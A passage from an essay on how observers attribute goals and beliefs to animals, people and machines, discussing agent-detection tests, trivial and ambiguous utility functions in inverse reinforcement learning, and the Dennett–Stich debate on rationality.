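| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | Right |

In the third row, the cheese hasn't moved, but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the side opposite its step. A mouse with the habit of stepping toward the cheese will step right and usually miss it, while a mouse that adapts to the effects of its steps will learn to step left. In the last row, the ice is more slippery than at first, but stepping right is still best, so either mouse would step right and we couldn't tell which kind it was. An experimenter has to change the circumstances enough that reaching the goal requires a different action.

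This method works even though the mouse makes only one choice between two options. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' test works less well in this case, because no description of a single two-way choice can be much shorter than the choice itself.

A further experiment can distinguish an end from a means, which the MEG score could not always do. Suppose we give the mouse cheese on half of its runs, wherever it ends up. If it wanted to be on the right only because the cheese was there, it will stop adjusting its steps when we change the ice. If it still adjusts them, it must have some other reason to prefer one side, perhaps warmth.

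A system that can't adapt fails the test. A thermostat, for example, wouldn't change its behavior if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They make a similar point about programs that learn by trial and error. The training process would produce a different program if actions had different effects, but once training stops, the program itself generally won't adapt. This distinction helps explain where a system's behavior came from, but predicting what the finished program will do still requires testing that program.

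Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies choices and goals, but only if agents make the best choice after every change. The procedure can also miscount agents, for example by treating a person and a robot with the same goal as one agent. It works only with the variables somebody has chosen to record. If we recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese, reaching a certain position would appear to be the mouse's ultimate goal.

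Some animals fail when the effects of their actions are reversed. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment in which chicks had to walk away from a food cup to reach it. The cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so it retreated from a chick that ran toward it and caught up with one that walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, they were not acting as agents in that runway, although chicks look for food in many ways elsewhere. The experiment shows that a goal may predict an animal's behavior very well until we change something that rarely changes in nature, but I don't think it refutes the idea that chicks want food.

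### Where a goal stops

A chess program defends its queen, and if we change the position so that a different piece attacks the queen, the program will find a different defense. But it will do nothing if somebody overturns the board, or if its opponent cheats or pulls out the plug. A reader of Soares's post used this example to argue that chess programs don't want to win. If we insist that they do, he added, the word "want" is no help in predicting how they will behave in the real world.

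Another reader answered that the program wants to win within the space it operates in. That seems right. The program receives positions and returns legal moves, and within those limits its goal predicts its moves in a huge number of positions. The test shows that we should attribute a goal about the game, not about the room where people are playing it. We should also keep the program's goals separate from those of its makers. *The Road to Wanting* notes that the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and become famous, but the computer wasn't trying to make them famous.

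If the program does nothing when someone overturns the board, we can't tell whether it lacks the goal of protecting the game or just the means. It has no camera to see the board and no arm to pick it up. If we gave it both, along with enough information to use them, and it still did nothing, we would have better evidence that its goal covers only the play on the board.

The most famous test of this kind involves a female *Sphex* wasp, which paralyzes a cricket to feed her young. She leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside briefly, then comes out and drags it in. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. This happens forty times, and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in. Dennett retold the story over three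 decades, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the results were mixed. Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist, first described the test in 1879. He reported forty repetitions with one wasp, and the same behavior in all the others he tried in that colony. In a second colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight in, and her neighbors eventually did the same. The next day, in yet another place, the wasps repeated their routine every time.

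The naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex*, and she too pulled her prey straight in after they had moved it several times. Wooldridge left this result out, although his apparent source, a popular science book from 1931, mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Keijzer concludes that digger wasps very often don't repeat themselves endlessly, and that they sometimes have practical reasons to inspect the burrow again.

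Fabre's forty trials are strong evidence about one wasp but much weaker evidence about her species. Even her behavior was only partly rigid, since she repeated the inspection every time but also brought the cricket back to the entrance whenever he moved it. *The Road to Wanting* suggests that the wasps that began to skip the inspection may have learned from failure, or may just have been following slightly less rigid rules. To help decide between these explanations, an experimenter could block the burrow after a wasp has begun to skip the inspection and see whether she starts inspecting it again.

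Other insects also cope with interference. Caddis-fly larvae build a protective case from rectangular pieces of leaf in a staggered pattern. If an experimenter cuts the front edge smooth, the larva cuts pieces of a different shape to restore the pattern, as Heyes recounts in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (1987). The biologist Donald Griffin thought this flexibility suggested conscious thinking. The repair is good evidence that the larva doesn't just repeat a fixed sequence of movements, but it gives us no reason to infer consciousness.

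### What a vervet's alarm call is for

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1983) used these calls to show how the intentional stance could help researchers study animals. He imagined that a vervet, Tom, sees a leopard and gives the leopard call near another vervet, Sam. He then listed increasingly ambitious explanations for Tom's call. An explanation's order is the number of beliefs, wants and similar states it places one inside another.

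| Order | Why Tom calls |
|---|---|
| Zero | Seeing a leopard makes him anxious in a particular way, and the call is a symptom. Eagles and snakes produce other anxieties and other calls. |
| First | He wants Sam to run into the trees. |
| Second | He wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard. |
| Third | He wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees. |
| Fourth | He wants Sam to recognize that Tom wants him to believe that there is a leopard. |

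In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published experiments on the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. They recorded the calls in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and played them there from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around. Vervets on the ground tended to run into the trees after a leopard call, look up or run into bushes after an eagle call, and look down after a snake call. The researchers also varied the length and loudness of the recordings, and the vervets still responded differently to each type of call.

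There was no predator, so the listeners could not have been responding to one they had seen. The vervets also responded differently to the three calls, which counts against the idea that every call just means "look around." And if the calls had only expressed how frightened the caller was, changing their loudness should have had a larger effect.

However, the playbacks changed what the listeners heard, while Dennett's explanations are mainly about what the caller wants. The vervets ran into the trees even though the call came from a loudspeaker, which wants nothing. All five explanations in the table are consistent with that, including the lowest, because Dennett gave it a separate anxiety for each predator. The experiments ruled out simpler accounts of the calls but did not show which of the five explanations fits Tom.

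To learn why Tom calls, we have to change the circumstances. If the call is only a symptom of anxiety, he should also give it when he is alone. Dennett reports that lone males traveling between groups climb a tree silently when they see a leopard. That counts against the simplest reflex, but a skeptic can reply that the reflex needs both a leopard and a companion. Dennett also repeats a story from Seyfarth about a fight between two groups of vervets. A monkey on the losing side gave the leopard call when there was no leopard, and all the monkeys ran for the trees, which ended the fight. But a single false alarm, even a well-timed one, could be a mistake.

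The first-order and second-order explanations make different predictions when Sam has seen the leopard but hasn't moved. Tom still has a reason to call if he wants Sam in the trees, but not if he only wants Sam to know about the leopard. Cheney and Seyfarth later reported that vervets go on calling long after the whole group has seen a predator. In experiments with captive macaques, they found that mothers who had seen a danger didn't call more when their young were unaware of it. These results count against the second-order explanation, though not decisively. Leopards hunt by surprise, so a vervet might also keep calling to drive the leopard away.

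Heyes doubted that this method gives researchers enough guidance. When several explanations fit, Dennett advised preferring the lower-order ones, provided that the animal still counts as rational. Heyes objected that Dennett never made clear what being rational involves. A skeptic can always add another condition to a reflex, and an enthusiast another belief, so the choice between explanations may depend heavily on an undefined standard of rationality.

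Heyes also argued that Dennett had no workable rule for when to use the intentional stance. In some places he recommends it for anything that selection has shaped, and in others only as a last resort when mechanistic explanations fail. These recommendations conflict in the case of bees that remove dead bees from the hive. Natural selection presumably produced this behavior, but the bees are responding to oleic acid, which dead bees give off. Dennett accepts the chemical explanation in this case, and Heyes asked what general rule led him to it.

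In this case, an experiment can answer the question when the general rules do not. The biologist Edward O. Wilson put oleic acid on live ants, and their nestmates carried them, still moving, to the refuse pile. Anyone who assumed the ants wanted to get rid of the dead would have wrongly predicted that they would leave live nestmates alone. For vervets, the audience effect does not resolve Heyes's conflict, because selection has surely shaped their calls and a reflex that occurs only under the right conditions might still explain them.

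Heyes's other main objection is that Dennett compared intentional descriptions only with behaviorist descriptions of stimuli and responses, and ignored the functional descriptions that biologists already use, such as "the call gets other vervets out of a leopard's reach." Words like "believe" may also mislead by making animals seem too much like us. For example, Heyes mentions that psychologists assumed rodents learn from each other by sight, even when they were nearly blind.

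This is a strong objection, and changing the effect of Tom's call is one way to answer it. Suppose the other vervets stopped responding to his leopard call but still responded to some other signal. If he wants them in the trees, he should learn to use the other signal. If his call merely evolved because it usually sends them there, he may go on giving it, like the chicks that kept chasing the food. We can't tell from the functional description which to expect. The experiment would be very hard to do with wild monkeys, because researchers would have to control how a whole group responds to one caller long enough for him to learn from it.

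## Ruling out goals that would fit any behavior

So far the predictor has always attributed a particular goal to the system, such as cheese, a balloon or checkmate. If he may choose any goal, he can find one that fits whatever the system does. Suppose a robot lies on the floor twitching at random. The predictor can assign utility 1 to the exact series of twitches it made and 0 to every other series. The robot has then achieved the highest possible utility, so by this standard it is a perfect maximizer.

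### The twitching robot

Say the robot twitches either left (L) or right (R) at each step, and its first three twitches are L, L, R. The goal that fits it perfectly is:

$$U(\text{history}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first three twitches are L, L, R} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each of the eight possible series of three twitches has a goal like this. If the robot had twitched R, L, R, we would have given utility 1 to that series instead.

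This goal doesn't help us predict the fourth twitch, because it covers only the first three, so L and R are equally good. We could extend it by giving utility 1 to L, L, R, L or to L, L, R, R. Both extended goals fit everything the robot has done, but they imply different fourth twitches. With no reason to prefer one, we should give L and R a probability of 0.5 each, as we would have without any goal. The goal doesn't shorten the description either, because picking one series out of eight takes 3 bits, the same as listing the twitches. The desires Dennett gave his lectern have the same defect, since he chose them to match what it was going to do anyway.

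By contrast, if a robot wanted to twitch as much as possible, we could predict that it would recharge its battery and avoid anyone who tried to hold it still. If it did neither, we would have evidence that it didn't have this goal.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the point about twitching against an argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. On Katja Grace's (2021) reconstruction, the argument starts from the claim that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own standards, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. Capable AI systems will tend to avoid such losses, so they will come to maximize expected utility, and therefore to pursue goals. Shah objected to the last step. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so learning that a system maximizes one doesn't tell us that it will do anything we would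 recognize as pursuing a goal.

Even paying to end up where you started can be rational. Grace gives the example of a traveler who buys a ticket to Paris and then another one home. If the traveler wanted a trip to Paris, the airline hasn't tricked them out of their money.

Grace accepts that any behavior is consistent with maximizing utility. One of her two replies is that an argument can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. This is correct, but it helps only if some goals are more likely than others. If each of the 16 possible series of four twitches is equally likely to be the robot's favorite, then after L, L, R the chance that the next twitch is L is still 0.5. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that goals about lasting results are more common than goals about exact series of twitches. That assumption is reasonable for most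 animals and many machines.

In the same post for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, she also replies that a system can look consistent from outside without being consistent inside. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars stay still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Likewise, a twitching creature might have real preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and if it can notice this and change itself, it will stop twitching.

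The car example shows that knowing what is inside a system can improve a prediction, but someone who has only seen two parked cars doesn't have that knowledge. Grace also concedes that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a creature, or whether her argument applies to a creature that only has tendencies to behave in certain ways.

### An imagined environment for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) worked out how far the problem extends. They treat a system as a process that produces an output and receives an input at every step. Its outputs may be random and may depend on its earlier inputs. They ignore how the system works inside but assume that an observer knows how it would respond to every possible series of inputs, which is much more than anyone could learn by watching it once.

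The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs, sends it inputs, and has a success signal the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy would have a higher probability of success in this environment, the observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and goal that the environment represents. The environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system supposedly believes. For example, a thermostat on a shop shelf could be optimal for an imagined house that needs heating.

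McGregor and colleagues find that every system is optimal for some environment. For example, if success is impossible in an environment, every policy has zero probability of success there. No policy does better than any other, so every system is optimal for that environment, whether it is a rock or a chess grandmaster.

We could try to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system, meaning one that never chooses at random, meets this requirement for some environment, and that no other system does.

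Suppose the twitching robot is in an environment where the correct series of twitches is L, L, R. After each correct twitch, the environment signals success with probability 0.5, and after a wrong twitch it never signals success again. A robot that makes all three twitches correctly has a 0.875 chance of at least one success, because it fails only if no signal comes after any of them. If only its last twitch is wrong, the chance is 0.75. An earlier mistake lowers the chance further, so L, L, R is the only optimal series. We can build an environment like this for any deterministic system, even one that responds to inputs, by never signaling success again after an action that differs from what the system would do.

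A robot that tosses a coin for its third twitch has a 0.8125 chance of success in this environment, halfway between 0.875 and 0.75. In general, a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So if a random policy is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes are optimal too, and the random policy isn't the only optimal one.

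This requirement therefore wrongly includes a clock, which is the only optimal policy for some environment, and excludes a mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese 90% of the time and otherwise errs at random. This classification doesn't help us predict what will happen when we move the cheese.

The result changes when the system's abilities are limited. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form of it, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves the road too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits with probability $q$ each time, he succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $q = 0.5$. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. So random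 behavior can be uniquely optimal for a goal, but we can recognize this only if we already know what the system can't do.

One could also require that the attributed beliefs change sensibly as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that this requirement excludes nothing if the system's memory and other abilities are unlimited, because a policy that is optimal for an environment will still be optimal, one step later, for a suitably updated version of that environment.

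Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. After its first step, there is a 0.9 probability that it has already succeeded and is in a place where action A would bring a second success. There is a 0.1 probability that it hasn't succeeded and is in a place where only action B works. It can't tell the two places apart. It should choose B, even though it is probably where A works, because a second success adds nothing. To make sense of this choice, we can attribute beliefs that the system updated as though it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, which is odd because it probably has.

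McGregor and colleagues don't offer a way to decide which of the many permissible attributions is better, and they consider this an important gap. They suspect it will rarely if ever be useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or else fail. They are surely right, because the observer in their framework has to know everything the system would do before writing that belief down, which leaves nothing to predict.

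### Looking for beliefs inside the system

Biehl and Virgo's 2022 test doesn't avoid the problem, even though it looks for beliefs in a system's internal states rather than relying on behavior alone. The beliefs only have to be consistent, so a machine can pass even if the world is nothing like what it supposedly believes.

Biehl and Virgo describe a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. They interpret the number as the probability the machine assigns to something hidden being in condition 1 rather than condition 2. If the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1, the number changes to 0.25. Under this interpretation, the machine was certain of condition 2, and the hidden thing then had an even chance of switching to condition 1. Input 1 is three times as probable in condition 2 as in condition 1, so Bayes' rule gives condition 1 a probability of 0.25, which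 matches the machine's new number. The machine produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other output otherwise, which is the best rule for the goal that the interpretation gives the machine.

Most ways of assigning beliefs to this machine's states would fail such a check, so the test constrains individual interpretations, but it doesn't exclude trivial ones. For example, a turnstile unlocks when somebody inserts a coin and locks again when somebody pushes through. We can interpret it as believing that a second turnstile somewhere receives the same coins and pushes, and as wanting its own bar to match. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update perfectly and it always does what it believes is best. We can make up a twin like this for any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. McGregor and colleagues similarly remark that the conditions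 for consistent beliefs in earlier work of this kind are relatively weak.

A consistent interpretation doesn't show that its beliefs and goal are useful, because we may have copied them from the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism still helps in other ways.

### Trivial goals and ambiguous ones

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward (the utility it receives at each step) from its behavior, much as inverse planning infers a destination from a path. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, computer scientists studying this problem, pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero in every situation makes every policy optimal.

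A goal is trivial if we could have made it fit whatever the system did. Giving every action zero reward is trivial because it makes all actions equally good, and the twitching robot's goal is trivial because we wrote it after watching the robot. An attribution is ambiguous if several goals fit the behavior but each could have failed to fit. If a mouse runs to a corner where there is cheese, it may want the cheese or it may want to be in the corner. Neither goal would have fit if the mouse had run somewhere else.

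Some ambiguity is harmless. If we add 10 to every reward, or double them all, the agent still prefers the same things. Other ambiguity disappears when we watch the agent in more environments, such as when we move the mouse's cheese. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a kind that is neither harmless nor removed by watching the agent in more environments, which arises when we don't know how well the agent pursues what it wants.

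They split an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

We observe only the agent's policy $\pi$, meaning how it acts. For any reward, some planner would turn it into that behavior. So unless we assume some limit on how irrational the agent can be, its behavior is no evidence about what it wants.

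A chess player who keeps passing up chances to give checkmate may want her son to win his first game, as in an earlier example, or she may want to win but choose badly. The table shows how two opposite goals can each produce either behavior.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does when she could give checkmate |
|---|---|---|
| To win | The best move for her goal | Gives checkmate |
| To lose | The worst move for her goal | Gives checkmate |
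| To win | The worst move for her goal | Avoids it |
| To lose | The best move for her goal | Avoids it |

In the notation of Armstrong and Mindermann, $-R$ is the reversed reward, and $-p$ is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Reversing both changes nothing:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The softmax rule has the same property, which is why a negative $\beta$ could describe the mouse that avoided the cheese.

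Ordinary bad play is easier to distinguish from deliberate losing. In the position with 25 legal moves, a weak player with $\beta = 2$ who wanted to win would give checkmate with probability 0.19. If a player has 20 such chances and passes up all of them, the odds favor a deliberate loser over a weak player by about 70 to 1. Losing every time takes skill, because a careless player sometimes wins by accident. The only way to explain it as an attempt to win is to assume a planner that reliably picks the worst move.

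Sometimes the uncertainty is about beliefs instead of skill. In an example from *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice calls a bet against Bob in a poker game. She might want money and expect to win the hand, or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and expect to lose.

It may not matter for prediction which account is correct. If a player would make the same moves whether she was trying to win and playing badly or losing on purpose, both accounts predict her moves equally well. Their predictions differ if her way of choosing changes. After lessons, a bad player who wants to win should start winning, whereas a deliberate loser should lose more convincingly. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that would learn what people want and then act on it. If such a machine inferred that she wanted to lose when she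 wanted to win, it would use its full ability to make her lose.

### Why the simplest account isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of what somebody wants (the reward) and how she pursues it (the planner) doesn't help rule out goals that would fit any behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both.

Any such account lets us work out what the person will do, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behavior. But we can turn that description into a trivial account by adding a few lines, saying either that she wants nothing and simply behaves like this, or that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, like the twitching robot. Both trivial accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be. The reversed account is also nearly as short as the original, since it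 only adds two minus signs.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which describing a mouse by its goal saved bits. The shortest description of the mouse's moves might itself be a path-finding rule plus the location of the cheese. A trivial account can include both and add that the mouse wants nothing. Because the savings come from the path-finding rule, they are evidence that the rule predicts well, but they can't show that "wants" is the right label for part of it. This limit doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict where the mouse will go next.

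Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account we would consider reasonable is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how irrational the person is. In one study, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures, or even the same person on different occasions, may judge this differently, so the behavior alone doesn't settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. Their result about reversed goals is firmer because it requires only a programming language in which reversing something is easy.

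### What each remedy can do

The table lists four ways to restrict the goals we attribute, and how each affects the two problems.

| Remedy | Does it exclude trivial goals? | Does it reduce ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the goal before new data arrive | Yes. They do no better than chance. | Only between goals that predict different things |
| Limit the goals allowed | Yes, if some behavior then fits none of them | Yes, but it may exclude the true goal |
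| Reuse one goal across settings | It excludes goals written case by case, but not zero reward | Yes, but not between a goal and its reversal |
| Assume something about competence | No | Yes, including between a goal and its reversal |

The simplest remedy is to fix the goal beforehand. Somebody who uses a trivial goal to predict the robot's next ten twitches has to guess which of 1,024 series will get utility 1. If the twitches are random, he has a chance of about 0.001 of getting them all right. Zero reward makes every series equally good, so using it to predict the twitches is no better than chance either. We also have to count how many goals he tried, because if he writes down 1,000 different series in advance and reports only the best, the chance that one of them is completely right is about 0.98. New data won't tell us whether the chess player is losing on purpose if both accounts predict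 the same moves.

Limiting the goals works only if the limit is tight enough. Suppose each twitch moves the robot one square left or right along a row, and we allow only goals about where it ends up after three moves. L, L, R ends one square to the left of where it started, and so do L, R, L and R, L, L. After seeing L, L, someone who already took that square to be the goal would correctly predict R. But every series ends somewhere, so some goal of this kind still fits each one. Suppose we also assume, as we might for an agent in a maze, that the robot can stay still and avoids unnecessary steps. Then L, L, R fits none of these goals, because the robot could have reached the same square in one step and stopped.

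Early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning used a different limit. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, these algorithms looked for the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. This excludes zero reward, under which no policy does better than another. But it wouldn't exclude the twitching robot's goal, under which the robot beats every alternative by the largest possible margin, so we would need another limit too.

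Limiting the goals we consider may rule out real ones. Dancers care about the exact movements they make, and Grace's traveler cares about more than where she ends up. Orseau and colleagues' test allowed only four balloons as possible goals. This kept the test from being trivial, but it would have missed a triangle with any other goal.

Requiring one goal to apply in many settings excludes goals that we would have to rewrite for each one. The robot's L, L, R doesn't apply to a staircase, so we would have to add another series, while "It wants the cheese" covers every maze with cheese in it. New settings also reduce ambiguity. If an agent always chose perfectly, watching it in every possible environment would identify its reward, apart from differences that never affect its choices. But if the chess player wants to win and always picks the worst move, no position will distinguish her from somebody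 who wants to lose and always picks the best move for losing, because the reversed reward and the reversed planner cancel out in every environment. We also have to allow for goals that change, since a mouse that ignores cheese after a large meal may not be hungry.

We need an assumption about competence to decide between a goal and its reversal. For example, we could assume that somebody who knows the rules of chess doesn't systematically pick the worst move. If she always avoids checkmating her opponent, we would conclude that she wants to lose. Such an assumption doesn't rule out trivial goals, since a perfectly competent agent could still have the robot's goal or no preferences.

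We might test the assumption by offering her money to solve chess puzzles. If she finds every checkmate, she can evidently see them. But the test works only if she wants the money and tries to get it, so we have to assume something about her goals and competence in the new setting to learn about them in the original one. That assumption is reasonable, since most people want money. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observations alone can't justify every assumption of this kind. They call these assumptions normative, and infer that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

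We don't have to assume that agents are nearly perfect. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah describes inferring the reward together with what he loosely calls a "planning module," which contains the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a method, which they consider a promising first try, that starts with a planner that makes only random errors and then adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic ones. The method learns from the data how the agent goes wrong, but it still has to start by assuming that the agent is roughly rational.

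Looking at the mechanism can also help, because two algorithms may produce the same outputs in different ways. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* examines algorithms for the poker game and tries to infer their goals from how they represent the situation. If Alice's algorithm calculated how much money she would win and never considered Bob's mood, it would be hard to argue that she was trying to please him. But the mechanism may not settle every case. One programmer might write a chess program that picks the move with the lowest score, and another might negate the same scores and pick the highest. The two programs will always make the same move, so it would be odd to say that only one of them was trying to lose.

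## Predicting agents that reason badly

We can assume that an agent is competent without assuming that it is perfectly competent. People miscalculate, forget what they know and want things that harm them, yet others can still predict much of what they do. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued against Dennett that if we can predict agents who fall well short of rationality, then our predictions can't depend on an ideal of rationality.

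### The boy at the lemonade stand

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) imagines a neighborhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him the wrong change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat a customer out of 2 cents. Dennett, by contrast, had written that when a prediction fails, we first revise what we think the person knows or wants, and only later question his rationality.

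We often explain people's actions by their faulty reasoning. In another of Stich's examples, an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake in a hand calculation, or seen a nearby asteroid through the window but forgotten to allow for its gravity. Both explanations make sense, but neither fits an ideally rational agent, who would believe everything that follows from what he knows. Desires can be irrational too. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he sees a chocolate bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it.

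Some mistakes are regular enough to predict. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a puzzle by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Four cards each have one half covered. Card (a) shows a circle on its left half, and card (b) an empty left half. Card (c) shows a circle on its right half, and card (d) an empty right half. People are asked which cards they must uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right.

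The answer is (a) and (d), because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. Five of 128 university students got this right, fewer than the roughly eight expected from random choices. In Wason and Johnson-Laird's totals, 59 students chose (a) and (c), and 42 chose only (a). Someone who predicted that every student would reason correctly would have been right in about 4% of cases, compared with about 46% for someone who predicted that every student would choose (a) and (c).

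Psychologists describe errors in reasoning in terms of what people believe and are trying to do. Stich argues that this field of research would be incoherent if only ideally rational agents could have beliefs.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, adds details to the lemonade stand example. A glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, slap his forehead, apologize and hand over two more cents. He will be surprised because he thought the change was right, and will pay because he knows he owes the money and wants to be honest. These predictions all treat him as rational.

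It is much harder to say what the boy believed when he gave the wrong change. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or he might have meant to pick up three pennies and lost track. He may have had no definite thought of either kind. Dennett concludes that where rationality breaks down, there may be no exact belief to attribute. To explain the error, he would drop to the design stance and look at how the boy subtracts or counts coins.

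I think this handles the boy's case well. "He isn't good at sums yet" describes a weakness in how he works rather than his reason for handing over 11 cents, so Stich has already moved partway to the design stance.

Other mistakes leave a person with a definite belief. Stich mentions a man who miscalculates the balance of his checking account. Suppose he has $90 and thinks he has $190. We can predict that he will be willing to write a check for $150 and will be surprised when it bounces. To predict this, we need to know what he thinks his balance is, but not where his arithmetic went wrong.

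Dennett had a more general reason for assuming rationality. He argued that unless we assume a system draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid, so we can't predict anything. He is right that we have to rule something out, but we can also do that by describing which mistakes the system makes. For the card puzzle, this worked far better than assuming correct reasoning.

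Dennett suggested that natural selection would make animals mostly rational. Stich replied that selection favors useful beliefs, which aren't always true. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids every similar food will be wrong about most of them, but it may live longer than one that keeps checking. We would better predict what it eats from this crude rule than from the evidence about which foods are safe.

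### Predicting others by their likeness to ourselves

Stich himself thinks we measure other people against ourselves. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he thinks we imagine ourselves in somebody's state of mind and describe it in the words we would naturally use if we were in it. We make arithmetic mistakes ourselves, so the boy's mistake doesn't puzzle us. We have trouble only when we can't imagine reasoning as somebody apparently did.

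He illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We accept that Oscar didn't believe what followed from his data. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes, but when it flashes, he does nothing. If he says that he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we start looking for a hidden motive. An ideally rational agent would have made neither mistake, so the ideal doesn't explain why we treat the two men differently.

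The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes a related account, in which we predict how someone will solve a problem by solving it ourselves and adjusting for obvious differences, such as in skill. According to *Simulation Theory*, the predictor makes a decision using pretend goals and beliefs, then expects the other person to make the same one. This can work even if the predictor reasons badly. Someone who wrongly chooses (a) and (c) in the card puzzle, and expects others to do the same, will predict their answers better than a logician who has never heard of the mistake.

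Dennett objected that he could also pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what he would do when the wind blows. His answer would depend on how much he knew about bridges, and he thought that pretending to have somebody's beliefs was no different. The comparison isn't very close, because a person can attempt a card puzzle but can't sway like a bridge. The objection works better against the adjustments for skill. An adult who subtracts 12 from 25 gets 13, so she can't predict that a boy will get it wrong unless she knows something about how boys do sums.

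Chess allows a rough comparison between predicting that a person will play the best move and predicting from the moves of similar players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine programs on online games, each using players of about the same strength. At best, these programs predicted slightly more than half of people's moves, while Stockfish, a much stronger program, matched only about 40%. Each of the nine was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Part of the gap probably comes from positions with several good moves, where Stockfish can choose a different move from a person who hasn't made a mistake. The programs also learned from a huge number of games, so their success doesn't show how people predict each other.

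Stich's examples show that we can predict familiar mistakes without comparing people to a perfect reasoner. But assuming that an agent reasons as we do works poorly when the agent is very unlike us. A weak player who imagines himself in a strong program's place will expect weak moves, and he would predict more accurately by looking for the best move he can find. Dennett's method also explains why the boy will hand over the two cents, but we could predict that just as well by assuming he is like us, since most of us would do the same.

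### Mixing the stances

When we know an agent's limit, we can predict its behavior from its goal in most situations and from its mechanism where the limit matters. In the earlier chess position, Black's bishop was attacking White's rook on b2, and White's queen was guarding d1 from a4. The queen then captured a pawn on a7, which allowed Black to give checkmate with rook to d1. Suppose White is a program that considers only its own next move. It gives checkmate if it can, and otherwise chooses the move that leaves it furthest ahead in pieces.

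White will take the pawn on a7 and lose at once, because the program can't consider either of Black's threats and the pawn is the only piece it can capture. Someone who knew that White wanted to win, but didn't know the program's limit, would expect it to move the rook to safety and keep d1 guarded.

To use this method, we work out both the best move overall and the best move as far ahead as the program can calculate. In many positions they are the same. For example, if Black leaves a queen undefended and taking it is safe, the program takes it, and we can ignore the limit on its calculation. When the two moves differ, we should predict the one that looks best within that limit.

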